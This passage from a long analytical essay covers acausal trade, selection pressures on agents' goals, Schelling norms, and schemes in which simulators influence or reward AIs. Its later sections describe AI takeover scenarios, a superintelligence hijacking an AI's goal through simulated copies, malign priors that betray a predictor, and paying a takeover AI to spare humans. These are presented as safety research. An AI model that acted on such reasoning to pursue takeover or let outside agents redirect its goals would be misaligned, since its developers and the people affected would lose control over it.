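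Both this model and the earlier ones take the pattern of meetings as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it includes how preferences affect who meets whom. If people could recognise others with the same preferences and always chose them as partners, everyone would meet only their own type, and σ would be 1. A counterparty that selects which agents to reward is also choosing partners, but choosing a distant partner does not bring the two together or give the partner more successors.

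### The secret handshake

Agents that cannot see each other's preferences may still recognise one another by a signal. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population in a stable but inferior outcome, where a few mutants have a signal that does not reduce their fitness. The mutants treat everyone without the signal as the rest of the population does, but coordinate on the better outcome when they meet one another. This mechanism, which Robson called a secret handshake, lets the mutants do at least as well as everyone else in every encounter, so they gradually take over.

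Whether the handshake lasts depends on what an impostor could gain. In the game with options A and B, an impostor that gives the signal gets nothing if it chooses B while its partner chooses A, so it does best by choosing A, as a real member would.

When cooperators recognize one another by a signal, an impostor can give the signal and then defect. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. If 10% of the population uses the signal honestly and everyone else defects, an honest user averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, while a single impostor averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Impostors therefore multiply until the signal no longer identifies cooperators, and cooperation collapses.

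If a counterparty rewards agents for appearing to share its goals, agents that don't share them can benefit by imitating those that do. Biologists call this kind of imitation *mimicry*. It spreads by filtering if impostors have more successors, but agents that know what the counterparty looks for can also pretend on purpose.

### How quickly filtering works

Suppose that 1% of a population holds a goal that others favour. In each round, each holder leaves 1.5 times as many successors as a non-holder does, and the holder's successors inherit the goal. The ratio of holders to non-holders starts at 1 to 99 and grows by half each round.

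| Rounds completed | Share that holds the favoured goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 20.6% |
| 11 | 46.6% |
| 12 | 56.7% |
| 20 | 97.1% |

Agents with the favoured goal become a majority in the twelfth round, though no agent has changed its goal. If they multiplied only 1.01 times as fast as the others, this would take 462 rounds.

Filtering on this scale needs many rounds and successors that inherit the goal. A single acausal deal has neither. The counterparty delivers its reward far away, so the agent gains no resources or successors at home. Even if the reward did multiply the agent once, the favoured goal's share would rise only from 1% to 1.5%.

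Local competition may work against agents that trade with distant ones, because they give up local resources for benefits elsewhere that don't help them compete. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its resources in every round on a distant counterparty's goals and otherwise grows as fast as its neighbours. After a hundred rounds, it has only about 37% as much as a neighbour that kept everything. The trade may still be worthwhile by the agent's own goals.

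The exception is an agent that wants more copies of itself to exist. A counterparty could reward the agent by copying it in the counterparty's region, and the copies would inherit the agent's goals. The copies would spread the counterparty's goals only if the agent had already adopted those goals, and the counterparty can make agents with those goals without the agent's help.

### Whether capable agents could copy the winners

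Evolutionary models usually treat an agent's preferences as fixed, so an agent with the wrong ones loses. But an agent that understands the competition might do better by imitating the winners. If agents that love hard work are winning, one that loves leisure could work just as hard until the competition ended, then spend its gains on leisure. Competition would still change how agents behaved, but their values would no longer affect who won.

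AI researchers use the term *strategy-stealing assumption*, from an essay by Paul Christiano, for the idea that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for others. A paperclip-maximiser and an agent that wants human happiness would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually did with them. If the assumption is right, the values that exist when agents become capable of this could last indefinitely.

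Some values may make it harder for an agent to copy a competitor's strategy. An agent that postpones its goals has to ensure that its later self and its successors still hold them. Suppose two agents double their resources every round, but one first uses 5% of its resources to check its successors' goals. After twenty rounds, it has only 36% as much as the agent that didn't check. It could skip the checks too, but only by risking the goals it wanted to protect. Competition would then favour agents that don't care what their successors want.

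How serious this problem is depends largely on how agents are built. If an agent's goals are stored in a separate component, it can improve everything else and copy that component unchanged, so checking takes almost no effort. Current AI systems have no such component, and keeping one part of a system fixed does not guarantee that the whole system will keep pursuing the same goals. Better methods of copying and inspecting minds could reduce the effort. But even a small lasting difference in growth adds up over many rounds, as the 462-round example shows.

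Some strategies also conflict with an agent's values. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy of lying, and one that wants to protect fragile creatures has to spend resources defending them. An agent that values expansion for its own sake may burn nearly everything it finds to spread slightly faster, and an agent that wants to use those resources could match that speed only by burning the resources it was competing for.

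Races in which everyone loses are a separate problem. The two firm owners would both gain from an agreement to reward only profit, so better ways of making binding agreements could help them avoid the race. An agent that values expansion for its own sake has no reason to sign such an agreement, because it likes what the race produces.

Strategy-stealing also fails if others respond to an agent's values rather than its actions. A bully does well in the fighting game because its opponents can see that it will always fight. If a selfish player fights when her opponents don't expect it, they will often fight back. To copy the bully's success, she must make others expect her to fight. She could do that by coming to like fighting, but a visible and binding commitment would work just as well without changing her goals.

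### Selection on decision procedures

Competition might favor some ways of making decisions over others, whatever the agents' goals are. Agents that others expect to keep a bargain receive more offers, and an agent that always does what looks best at the moment may be unable to create that expectation. This suggests that FDT and UDT agents should prosper at the expense of CDT agents.

DiGiovanni disagrees. He argues that competition selects agents whose observers respond in ways that benefit them, and that a CDT agent can get such responses by committing in advance. Suppose a predictor will toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, a CDT agent without a commitment refuses, because it gains nothing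 by paying. But before the predictor has studied it, the same agent would make a binding commitment to pay, because the commitment has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

One objection is that a CDT agent that makes all such commitments is really an updateless agent. DiGiovanni replies that the two agents have different reasons. The CDT agent commits because the predictor will examine it afterwards, so making the commitment has a causal benefit even if keeping the commitment does not.

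His argument covers predictors that the agent can influence. A CDT agent cannot influence a distant counterparty, so it has no such reason to commit, whereas an FDT agent might bargain anyway. The two agents can behave identically and do equally well among neighbours that observe and reward them. When they do, competition among those neighbours cannot favour the agent that would also trade at a distance.

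## Goals that serve many distant agents at once

The case for adoption has so far involved one partner, but an agent that trades without contact has no obvious reason to choose only one. The forum post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that nearly all writing on the subject describes two agents modelling each other in detail, although a real agent would have to consider more kinds of partner than there are atoms in the visible universe.

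No agent could adopt the goals of all these partners, because many of the goals conflict. It could still ask which goals would bring it the most help for the least sacrifice.

### Which goals attract trade

Armstrong discussed this question in his 2017 series of posts. His ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and one that likes green objects. Suppose each has enough metal for ten objects. Alone, the first makes ten staples of any colour and the second makes ten green objects of any shape. If both make green staples, each agent gets 20 objects it likes, because all 20 are both staples and green. Even if the dye used up a tenth of each agent's resources, each would still get 18 objects it likes instead of ten.

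Armstrong calls such goals *independent*, meaning that pursuing one barely interferes with the other. Clippy and Stapley gained from trade because their abilities differed, but two agents with independent goals could gain even if their abilities were identical. Two goals can each be independent of a third without being independent of each other. Making staples is independent of turning objects green and of turning them blue, but an agent that wants green objects and one that wants blue objects compete for the same surfaces.

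Popular goals attract more trade because more agents will give something in return for help with them, and the double decrease increases this advantage. Simple goals do well because partners can serve only the goals they can infer. But some goals are simple to describe and still impossible to serve from a distance. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants a network with as many named nodes as possible, where every node knows the name of every other. A distant partner could build a second network, but its nodes would not know the names in the first.

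How an agent values quantity also affects how easy it is to trade with. Suppose an agent's world contains 100 people with a happiness of 10 each, and a distant partner creates another 100 with a happiness of 8. Total happiness rises from 1,000 to 1,800, but average happiness falls from 10 to 9. An agent that cares about the total is easy to trade with, while one that cares about the average may prefer that its partners do nothing.

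Many goals lie between these extremes. An agent might value each unique flourishing human and discount duplicates, which become likely once distant agents have created enough people. Such an agent also responds to uncertainty differently from one that values the total. If each partner adds one unit, an agent that values the total is indifferent between one certain partner and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 partners. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the quantity, the certain partner is worth 1 and the gamble only 100/10,000, or 0.01.

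Armstrong expects agents that accept the widest range of deals as fair to join the largest trading networks, though they will probably gain less from each partner.

This affects which goals receive help, but it gives an agent little reason to change its own. Suppose the agent that wants high average happiness notices that agents who want high total happiness receive far more help. If it adopted their goal, distant partners might create the extra 100 people, and the average would fall to 9. The help would serve its new goal at the expense of its old one. The agent does better to keep its goal and offer a service to anyone who can help achieve it.

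### A deal made before anyone exists

The most inclusive deal Armstrong considers is a *pre-existence deal*, like the ones his disembodied negotiators made before the universe began. If all possible agents took part, they would maximise one joint utility function, based on how likely each set of values was to arise. This function would include the values of agents that never come to exist.

In a simple example, a coin toss decides whether the universe will contain an agent that likes staples or one that likes paperclips. The agent that exists will have enough metal to make 100 items, and each agent's utility is the square root of how many of the items it likes are made. Without a deal, each has a 50% chance of getting 100 items it likes, for an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree that whichever exists will make 50 of each, both are certain of a utility of √50, or about 7.07,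 so both prefer the deal before the toss.

If the coin has created the agent that likes staples, honouring the deal lowers its utility from 10 to 7.07, and no paperclip-lover exists to do the same in return. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against non-existence that is sold too late. An agent that expects to meet a predictor like Newcomb's can benefit by changing how it makes decisions beforehand, but no agent can change itself before it exists, and once it exists, joining the deal can only lower its utility.

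He also raises practical objections: the agents would need a common prior, and it is unclear how much effort they should make to exclude logically impossible agents. He allows that joining could benefit an agent if a large network of agents enforced the deal, or if the agent suspected it was a simulation run before its real counterpart existed. If the other possible worlds are real and the agent cares about them, the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

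Without such an exception, only an extremely updateless agent would honour the deal, because it would still compare 7.07 with 5. Builders could spread the joint function by making such agents. But the builders already exist too, and Armstrong sees no reason for humans to follow such a deal or to create agents that do.

### A compromise among agents that cooperate

Evidential cooperation leads to a similar joint function, but agents do not have to disregard their own existence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a commentary on Oesterheld's paper, describes the ideal case, in which all participants follow one *compromise utility function* that reflects how values are distributed among them. This function covers only agents that cooperate, unlike the function in a pre-existence deal.

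A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argues that if there is one best compromise, anyone who departs from it forgoes gains, so an agent's own values, which are one sample from the distribution of values across the universe, should guide its actions only to a very minor degree. On this view, the agent should mostly consider which values are common, who controls resources, and what it is well placed to do. In his own summary, Oesterheld argues more modestly that agents can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, and he recommends promoting moral pluralism and moral reflection.

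A compromise might leave an agent little room to pursue its own goal. Suppose the compromise weights each goal by the share of cooperators who hold it. If 1% hold the agent's goal and 30% hold another, the agent should work for its own goal only if it is at least 30 times better at serving that goal than the other.

An agent that followed this advice might spend nearly all its resources on goals it doesn't hold, but it would still be performing a service, as Alice does when she spends resources on Bob.

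The difference matters most when the agent builds successors. Oesterheld thinks we should ensure that our descendants cooperate in this way, because they will be smarter and better at finding out how to benefit distant agents. An agent could pass on its original goals and its way of making decisions, and its successors would continue the service. Building successors that valued the compromise for its own sake would instead be adoption. They would keep serving the compromise even after discovering that nobody reciprocated, which the original agent has no reason to want.

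### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade can also move spending towards shared goals that agents already hold weakly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and hardly values simulations of other people.

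Without an agreement, everyone chooses simulations, and each person gets a value of 1. If everyone agrees to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, for a value of 1,000. An agreement like this benefits everyone whenever the number of people exceeds the ratio of the value each places on simulations to the value she places on the same amount of the shared good.

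In a second example, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is what she spends on basic needs, y is what she spends on simulations of herself, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
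| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025, while a lone dollar spent on the shared good adds five trillionths, so nobody buys the shared good. If everyone else matches that dollar, total spending on it is $10 billion, which adds 0.05. The shared good is then the better purchase, and its share of spending rises from zero to 99%, though nobody's values have changed. Someone who placed no value on the shared good would gain nothing from the agreement and have no reason to adopt the others' goal.

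#### The temptation to stop caring

People who can affect one another have a reason to cheat, because each would prefer that everyone else fund the shared good while she keeps her simulations. Forethought considers a contract among 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own simulations. Each signatory pays $1 if at least 900 people sign. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

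An agent that can rewrite itself has another option. If it expects someone to offer a deal to everyone who cares about a shared good, it can alter itself in advance so that it no longer cares. It will then predictably refuse to contribute, so the deal's designer leaves it out and others provide what it originally wanted. But every agent has this incentive, and if they all act on it, there is no deal. The designer could commit to including anyone who had ever cared, but agents might rush to change themselves before the commitment was made. In this case, the expected response of others pushes agents to abandon a shared goal rather than adopt one.

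Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) removes the ordinary incentive to cheat, because an agent that keeps its money has evidence that similar agents keep theirs. It presumably also weakens the incentive to stop caring about the common goal, since similar agents would stop caring too. Whether an agent should pay depends on how many correlated agents share the common goal compared with how many share its private one.

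Suppose an agent values its private goal a thousand times as much as the common one. A hundred exact copies share its private goal, and a million other agents share only the common goal. If all their choices match the agent's, the ratio of agents supporting the common goal to those supporting the private one is about 10,000. This is more than 1,000, so the agent should fund the common goal. If the million others are only 1% correlated with it, the weighted ratio drops to about 100, and the agent should keep its money for its private goal. Writers at Forethought disagree about how often agents that decide alike also share private goals, and therefore about how large this ratio would be.

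The result also depends on the form of people's preferences. Forethought notes that people today often behave as if they gave a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes, regardless of how much each dollar achieves. Agreements would not change how much such people gave.

### Acausal normalcy

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that a civilisation should work out what distant civilisations broadly value and produce that, so that many reward it at once, rather than focus on one counterparty that might treat it badly. He also describes an "acausal society" in which each civilisation has some influence over the norms of behaviour that the others accept. For example, it might refuse certain kinds of trade as a form of embargo.

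This looks circular, because each civilisation supports a norm only if others would. Critch replies with Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement "civilisations support the norm", and let R be the sentence "if x is provable, then x is true". Suppose civilisations support the norm whenever R is provable. Then:

1. If x is true, R is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
2. Step 1 is itself provable, so anyone with a proof of x can construct a proof of R.
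3. A proof of R is enough to make civilisations support the norm. So if x is provable, x is true, which is exactly what R says.
4. Steps 1 to 3 therefore prove R, and civilisations support the norm.

This proof, like the FairBot proof, would work equally well for the opposite choice, so something else must determine which norms civilisations agree on.

Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. He thinks "get my consent before entering my home" is more likely to be widespread than "copy this season's fashions". He suggests that civilisations, similarly, should get consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. Such a norm would count against a counterparty that tried to spread its own goals.

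Survival pressures also support some norms. Species that don't want to exist tend to disappear, so most species that do exist want to continue existing and would not agree to a norm against it. Critch leaves open whether civilisations would value such norms for their own sake or only as a means to something else. He notes that evolution and discussion can turn one kind of value into the other over time. A civilisation could therefore go from serving a goal to adopting it, but because of its own history rather than a distant agent's reward.

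Wei Dai asked why this society would consist of norms, since civilisations might instead work out their ultimate values and merge their utility functions. Critch answered that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable, because a partner might have exaggerated its preferences to gain a larger share of the result. The civilisation also has to choose whether to add the functions, multiply them or combine them some other way. Critch thinks civilisations would need norms about boundaries to decide whether and how to merge.

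One reviewer of the essay doubts that distant norms would look so familiar, because those norms might reflect facts about who exists that nobody on Earth knows. If most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals, for example, there would be a norm against them that humans knew nothing about. The reviewer also points out that powerful agents have less to fear from others, so they may find the usual reasons for being nice less compelling. Another reader expects civilisations with grabby values to be the most influential participants, which would favour norms much less gentle than Critch's.

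### Schelling goodness

Critch developed the argument about norms in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). It builds on focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, if two friends must meet in Paris tomorrow and both know the phones are down, they will probably choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

Critch applies this to moral questions. He imagines asking every member of a population separately whether something is good or bad, when all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The *Schelling answer* is the one most of them would give. It is *cosmic* when the population includes all kinds of intelligent civilisation. The claim that stealing is cosmically Schelling-bad is therefore a prediction that most members of that population would answer "bad", and does not by itself imply that stealing is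 bad.

He defines stealing as taking resources from within an agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, so there is a short, general argument for "stealing is bad".
2. There is no comparably simple argument for "stealing is good". In a civilisation that endorsed theft, every part would have to spend heavily on guarding itself against every other part.
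3. Intelligent beings of many kinds could notice this difference.
4. Since they are all trying to match one another, each expects the others to notice it and to answer "bad". This makes "bad" an even safer choice.

In this argument, survival and growth filter the population, because norms that help groups, and then groups of groups, cooperate tend to produce larger civilisations. They also give the respondents a common basis for predicting one another, since every member of the population belongs to a civilisation that survived.

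Simple arguments can still lead to the wrong answer. In Critch's example, 10% of a population says "good" for a simple reason, 20% says "bad" for another simple reason, and 70% says "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knew only the simple reasons might guess that most say "bad", although 80% say "good".

The answer also depends on who is in the population. A reader who had lived in Paris most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he put the question to Google's AI model Gemini, its answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

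#### Whether other civilisations would ask the same question

One commenter objected that a civilisation which steals from outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural, because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If Critch had asked about each separately, that civilisation might expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replied that theft between groups is still theft when the groups belong to a larger system, and that it harms the larger system. His reply is weaker if few civilisations form such systems.

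Wei Dai offered a harder case, noting that he constantly shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources. He suggested that a civilisation of countless agents serving one central superintelligence might work this way throughout, and might regard stealing as good or never think of it as a moral matter. Critch replied that he had been working on a mathematical account of boundaries and had chosen "stealing" as the nearest English word for taking something across one, not because humans care about it.

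He also pointed out that he was only imagining everyone trying to agree, not assuming that they really are. A norm can be the Schelling answer even if almost nobody follows it. That makes his claim easier to defend but a weaker source of pressure on anyone's goals, because a civilisation can correctly identify the answer others would give and then ignore it.

Critch notes that an agent that follows widely recognisable norms has more potential partners and fewer damaging enemies. These are reasons to behave well while keeping one's own goals, and they are strongest among agents that may eventually meet. When a reader asked about stealing from civilisations with no causal contact, Critch said he expected a better account of causation to remove the need for a special case. The reader then asked whether survival and growth actually select for good conduct towards such civilisations. Critch's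 argument does not show that they do, since a civilisation may suffer for robbing its neighbours but loses nothing at home by disregarding a distant observer.

#### Whether good conduct can wait

The commenter Habryka suggested that Critch's method undermines itself. He thought most beings, if asked whether to follow their own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer, would probably say their own, because the argument for it is simpler. He added that he has no need to coordinate with other cosmic civilisations now. Another reader took him to mean that humanity can worry about being a good citizen of the wider universe once it has survived its current dangers.

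Critch claimed only that distant observers deserve more than zero attention, not that they should outweigh other concerns. A civilisation can reasonably wait to consider them if they judge it by what it eventually does with its resources. Waiting is riskier if they judge it by how it behaves while it is still weak, because it will already have given them that evidence by the time it has the resources to behave well.

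### Common goals and private ones

Suppose there are 100 counterparties, and each will devote 0.01 units to the goals of any agent it expects to help it. Sixty of them share one goal, and each of the 100 also has a private goal that nobody else values. An agent that serves the shared goal can gain up to 0.6 units, while one that serves a single counterparty's private goal gains 0.01. An agent that adopted that private goal as its own would do worse still, since it would have little reason to help the other 99.

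An agent with many counterparties therefore has more reason to serve the goals they share than the goals only one of them holds, but it still only has to serve those goals to earn the reward.

Agents won't always coordinate on the most widely shared goal. Forethought describes a nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone values. She can coordinate with a billion fellow nationalists or with 10 billion people worldwide. Each dollar she contributes brings ten times as much spending in the larger group, but on something worth a hundredth as much to her, so she prefers the smaller group. Agents that follow such incentives may form many separate groups, each pursuing a goal that its members already share or can serve alongside their own with few extra resources.

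## Counterparties that may be simulating the agent

A distant counterparty can deliver its reward only in places the agent will never reach, which has kept the selection pressure on agents' goals fairly weak so far. This limit doesn't apply if the counterparty is running the agent in a simulation. A simulator can watch everything the agent does, read its code, and then reward it, copy it or switch it off.

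If a counterparty is simulating the agent, two of the five premises behind adoption become much easier to satisfy. The simulator can reward agents directly, and it can inspect them to see whether they have converted or are only pretending. It can also filter goals by copying the agents whose goals it prefers. But it has more to gain from influencing agents outside its simulations, which may behave differently if they can't be sure they aren't simulated.

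### Which part of the relation is causal

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips has taken over a planet like Earth and is deciding whether to spare the people on it. If the AI is in a simulation whose owner rewards mercy, the owner will give it ten planets in the real universe for sparing them. If it is not in a simulation, sparing them means leaving one planet unused and getting nothing in return.

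Let s be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. The AI places no value on simulated planets, so by sparing the people it gains an average of 10 × s real planets and gives up an average of 1 − s. It does better by sparing them if s is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

Even a CDT agent can accept this deal, because if it is in the simulation, its mercy causes the simulator to reward it.

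A commenter on *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?*, a forum post about a similar scheme, points out that the AI's reasoning is causal, but the simulator's decision to set up the scheme makes sense only under an acausal decision theory. The simulator gains nothing from mercy inside its own simulation. It wants real AIs beyond its reach to be merciful, but neither the simulations nor the rewards cause them to be.

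The causal half of the deal therefore depends on the acausal half, because a CDT agent should take s seriously only if it thinks someone has an acausal reason to run such simulations or runs them for some other purpose.

### Changing what an AI believes about its surroundings

A simulator might also influence an AI without offering it anything. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose goal refers to the causes of what it senses. For example, its designers might tell it to work out who is typing at its keyboard and do what those people really want.

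A superintelligence elsewhere could run many copies of this AI, give them the same sensations as the original, and do the typing itself. If it runs 999 copies for every original, and the AI can't tell which one it is, the AI may conclude with 99.9% confidence that it should do what the superintelligence wants. Only its belief about who is typing has changed, so it has neither adopted the superintelligence's goals nor traded a service for something in return. For its designers, the result is as bad as if it had adopted those goals.

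Yudkowsky expects this attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sensations, including the possibility that it is in a simulation.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably follow a theory like FDT and care about what happens in its part of the world.
- New beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goal.

The superintelligence would use few resources on simulations to gain everything that the real AI later controls. It would do even better if the AI expected the simulations but the superintelligence never had to run them. Yudkowsky notes that the attack works through the AI's own model of distant superintelligences, so an AI that never thinks about them is safe from it. He recommends that designers keep AIs from thinking about them, except perhaps a fully autonomous AI. He would also prefer goals that include a check on something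 the AI senses directly, such as a switch that its programmers press, because a distant superintelligence can't press it.

Yudkowsky does not say which superintelligence would succeed. If several run copies of the AI with different typists, the AI may not consider any one typist more probable than its real programmers.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

A similar problem may affect a system that only makes predictions. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights are called the *universal prior*.

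*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post whose author doubts the argument, traces it to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller account. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs describe entire universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent beings.
2. These beings may work out that a predictor elsewhere is treating their universe as a hypothesis and reading its predictions from some part of it.
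3. They can simulate the predictor's world and write the correct observations in that place, so their program survives every test.
4. When an important prediction comes up, they write whatever will lead the predictor's users to act as they want.

Suppose the straightforward program for the predictor's observations is 300 bits long, and the program that contains these beings is 290 bits long. The shorter program has 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the other, so it determines the prediction.

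A detour through another universe could be shorter, possibly because the straightforward program has to pick out one predictor's observations from everything in its universe, while the beings need to consider only predictors whose decisions matter to them. If one stream of observations in a quadrillion matters, this saves them about 50 bits. Xu says that whether the detour is shorter overall depends on the properties of the other universe, including whether it is simpler than ours.

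Beings in different universes would want different predictions, so they would compete for control of the predictor. If one group's program is three bits shorter than another's, it has eight times the weight. This contest rewards accuracy until the moment of betrayal, and it favours beings whose universe happens to be simple, whatever they want. It can't change the predictor's goals, because a pure predictor has none.

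#### Doubts about the argument

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no computer can check every program. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that any real predictor would use an approximation, and that the argument may not apply to it. The same commenter doubts that the argument would hold up if stated formally.

Cole Wyeth, who wrote that post in 2025, came to take the argument more seriously but kept many reservations. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth considers this a mistake, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and he thinks distant agents may be able to exploit it.

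David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, the worry would remain even if real predictors didn't use it. Yudkowsky's version, for example, requires only an AI that infers the probable causes of its sensations.

### An AI built to be influenced

Yudkowsky regards influence from distant superintelligences as an attack. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) had proposed inviting it as a fallback, in case humans had to build a superintelligent AI before they knew how to give it good goals. If some distant superintelligences care about people, an AI that gives weight to what those superintelligences want might treat people better than one whose builders got its goals wrong.

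Bostrom would give the AI a *porous value*, a desire about a huge region of space that leaves almost all of that region free for other purposes. The AI might want every distant superintelligence to make one "cookie", such as a particular small data file. It can't make these cookies itself, so it has to trade for them. Each superintelligence uses almost no resources to make its file and receives some influence over what the AI does in return.

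Let U₁ be how well the AI achieves its main goal, and U₂ the fraction of distant superintelligences that make a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming U₁ is not negative, Bostrom sets the AI's utility at

U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where γ is the weight of the porous value. Suppose γ is 0.1, and the builders' mistake has produced an AI that wants paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Persuading 1% of superintelligences to make a cookie multiplies its utility by 1.001, so it would give up about one galaxy in a thousand, or 10⁸, for this.

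Bostrom gives the figure as 10⁹, which is ten times what his formula implies. He supposes that the superintelligences capture only 1% of the surplus, that 1% of them care about people at all, and that the ones that care give people 1% of the weight in their decisions. This leaves humanity 1,000 galaxies using his figure, or 100 using the corrected one. Either would be plenty if people mostly want things that a few galaxies can provide.

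The price stays low only if the builders define U₂ carefully:

- If U₂ is the fraction of all regions the size of the observable universe that contain a cookie, and only one such region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, no trade can raise U₂ enough for the AI to notice.
- If U₂ is the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, each has a reason to create copies of itself and so gain more influence. Together they might waste as much as the influence is worth, like bidders in an all-pay auction. Bostrom would therefore count only superintelligences that arose independently.
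- If too many superintelligences make cookies, each one's share of the influence falls to the cost of a cookie. The AI could care only about a fixed number of the nearest ones.
- If many AIs want the same cookies, each may leave the others to pay. The builders could require that a superintelligence make the cookie specifically to trade with their AI.

Choosing partners with suitable goals is harder. Bostrom considers using the human genome as the cookie, so that only superintelligences from human-like species would know what to make. In a small universe, probably nobody else would know the genome. In a large one, so many species would use their own genomes this way that almost any genome would be some AI's cookie, and a superintelligence with no connection to humans could make a random genome and still find a partner.

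In Bostrom's scheme, the AI is the counterparty, and distant superintelligences compete for its favour by making "cookies", files that they don't care about themselves, as a service to it. The AI wants cookies because its builders gave it that goal, so the competition hasn't changed anyone's goals.

### Paying AIs to spare people

Humans could also be the simulators. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity safely builds a superintelligence and spreads through space, it should simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators observe how it treats the people there. The calculation above uses Matolcsi's figure of ten planets as the reward for sparing them.

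To earn it, the AI must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave people otherwise unharmed, and change its code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. He would give two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some human population alive and free. An AI that refuses can expect at most a computer to run on.

Matolcsi expects a real AI to become more confident that it is real as it spreads through space, because nobody would bother to simulate so large a world. If it were merciful only as a service to possible simulators, it would stop at that point. To stay merciful, the AI must change its code before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.

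The AI adopts little here, since it adds one permanent rule to its goals and can still turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. Complete adoption would require it to give up far more. Suppose the real universe is as large as the one the AI could conquer, and the simulators offer each convert 1% of it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would then convert only if s were above 0.99.

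AIs that are easier to satisfy might go further and adopt human goals through a successor. Matolcsi imagines an AI that cares only about its own survival. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor with human goals, give it a 50% chance if it kept power but spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. Suppose that outside a simulation, the AI would certainly survive if it kept power and would have a 99% chance if it relied on a successor to protect it. Handing over power is then better for it than only sparing people if s, the probability that it is in a simulation, is above about 0.02.

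Matolcsi also proposes a way to reward an AI that deliberately lets its makers train it to have human goals. The simulators would save a copy from before the training, revive it outside the simulation and reward it. Because that copy still has the original goals, this avoids the difficulty Stapley had in rewarding a Clippy that no longer wanted paperclips.

#### Whether anyone would pay

Matolcsi wrote the post partly as evidence for future AIs that humans would go through with the plan. Wei Dai replied that nobody today can bind people who live after such a transition, and compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult would probably keep a promise to spend one part in a hundred million on action figures. Dai doubted that even this fraction would seem small to people who value every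 extra planet as much as the first.

The AI may also give up more than one planet by sparing people, because galaxies would move out of its reach if doing so delayed its expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are expanding too. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that they would compensate the AI for this loss.

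### How much reaches a rare branch

Nate Soares had already argued in an essay that decision theory would not rescue humanity from a hostile AI. His exchange with Matolcsi relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches and less probable outcomes have less weight. Humanity survives in some branches and loses to an AI in others, and the survivors would compensate AIs for sparing the humans who lost.

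Soares's first objection was that the surviving branches may have very little weight. If survival from the present position requires 75 coincidences, each with even odds, those branches have a weight of 2^−75, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Even by offering all the matter they controlled, the survivors could hardly obtain a single star for the losing branches.

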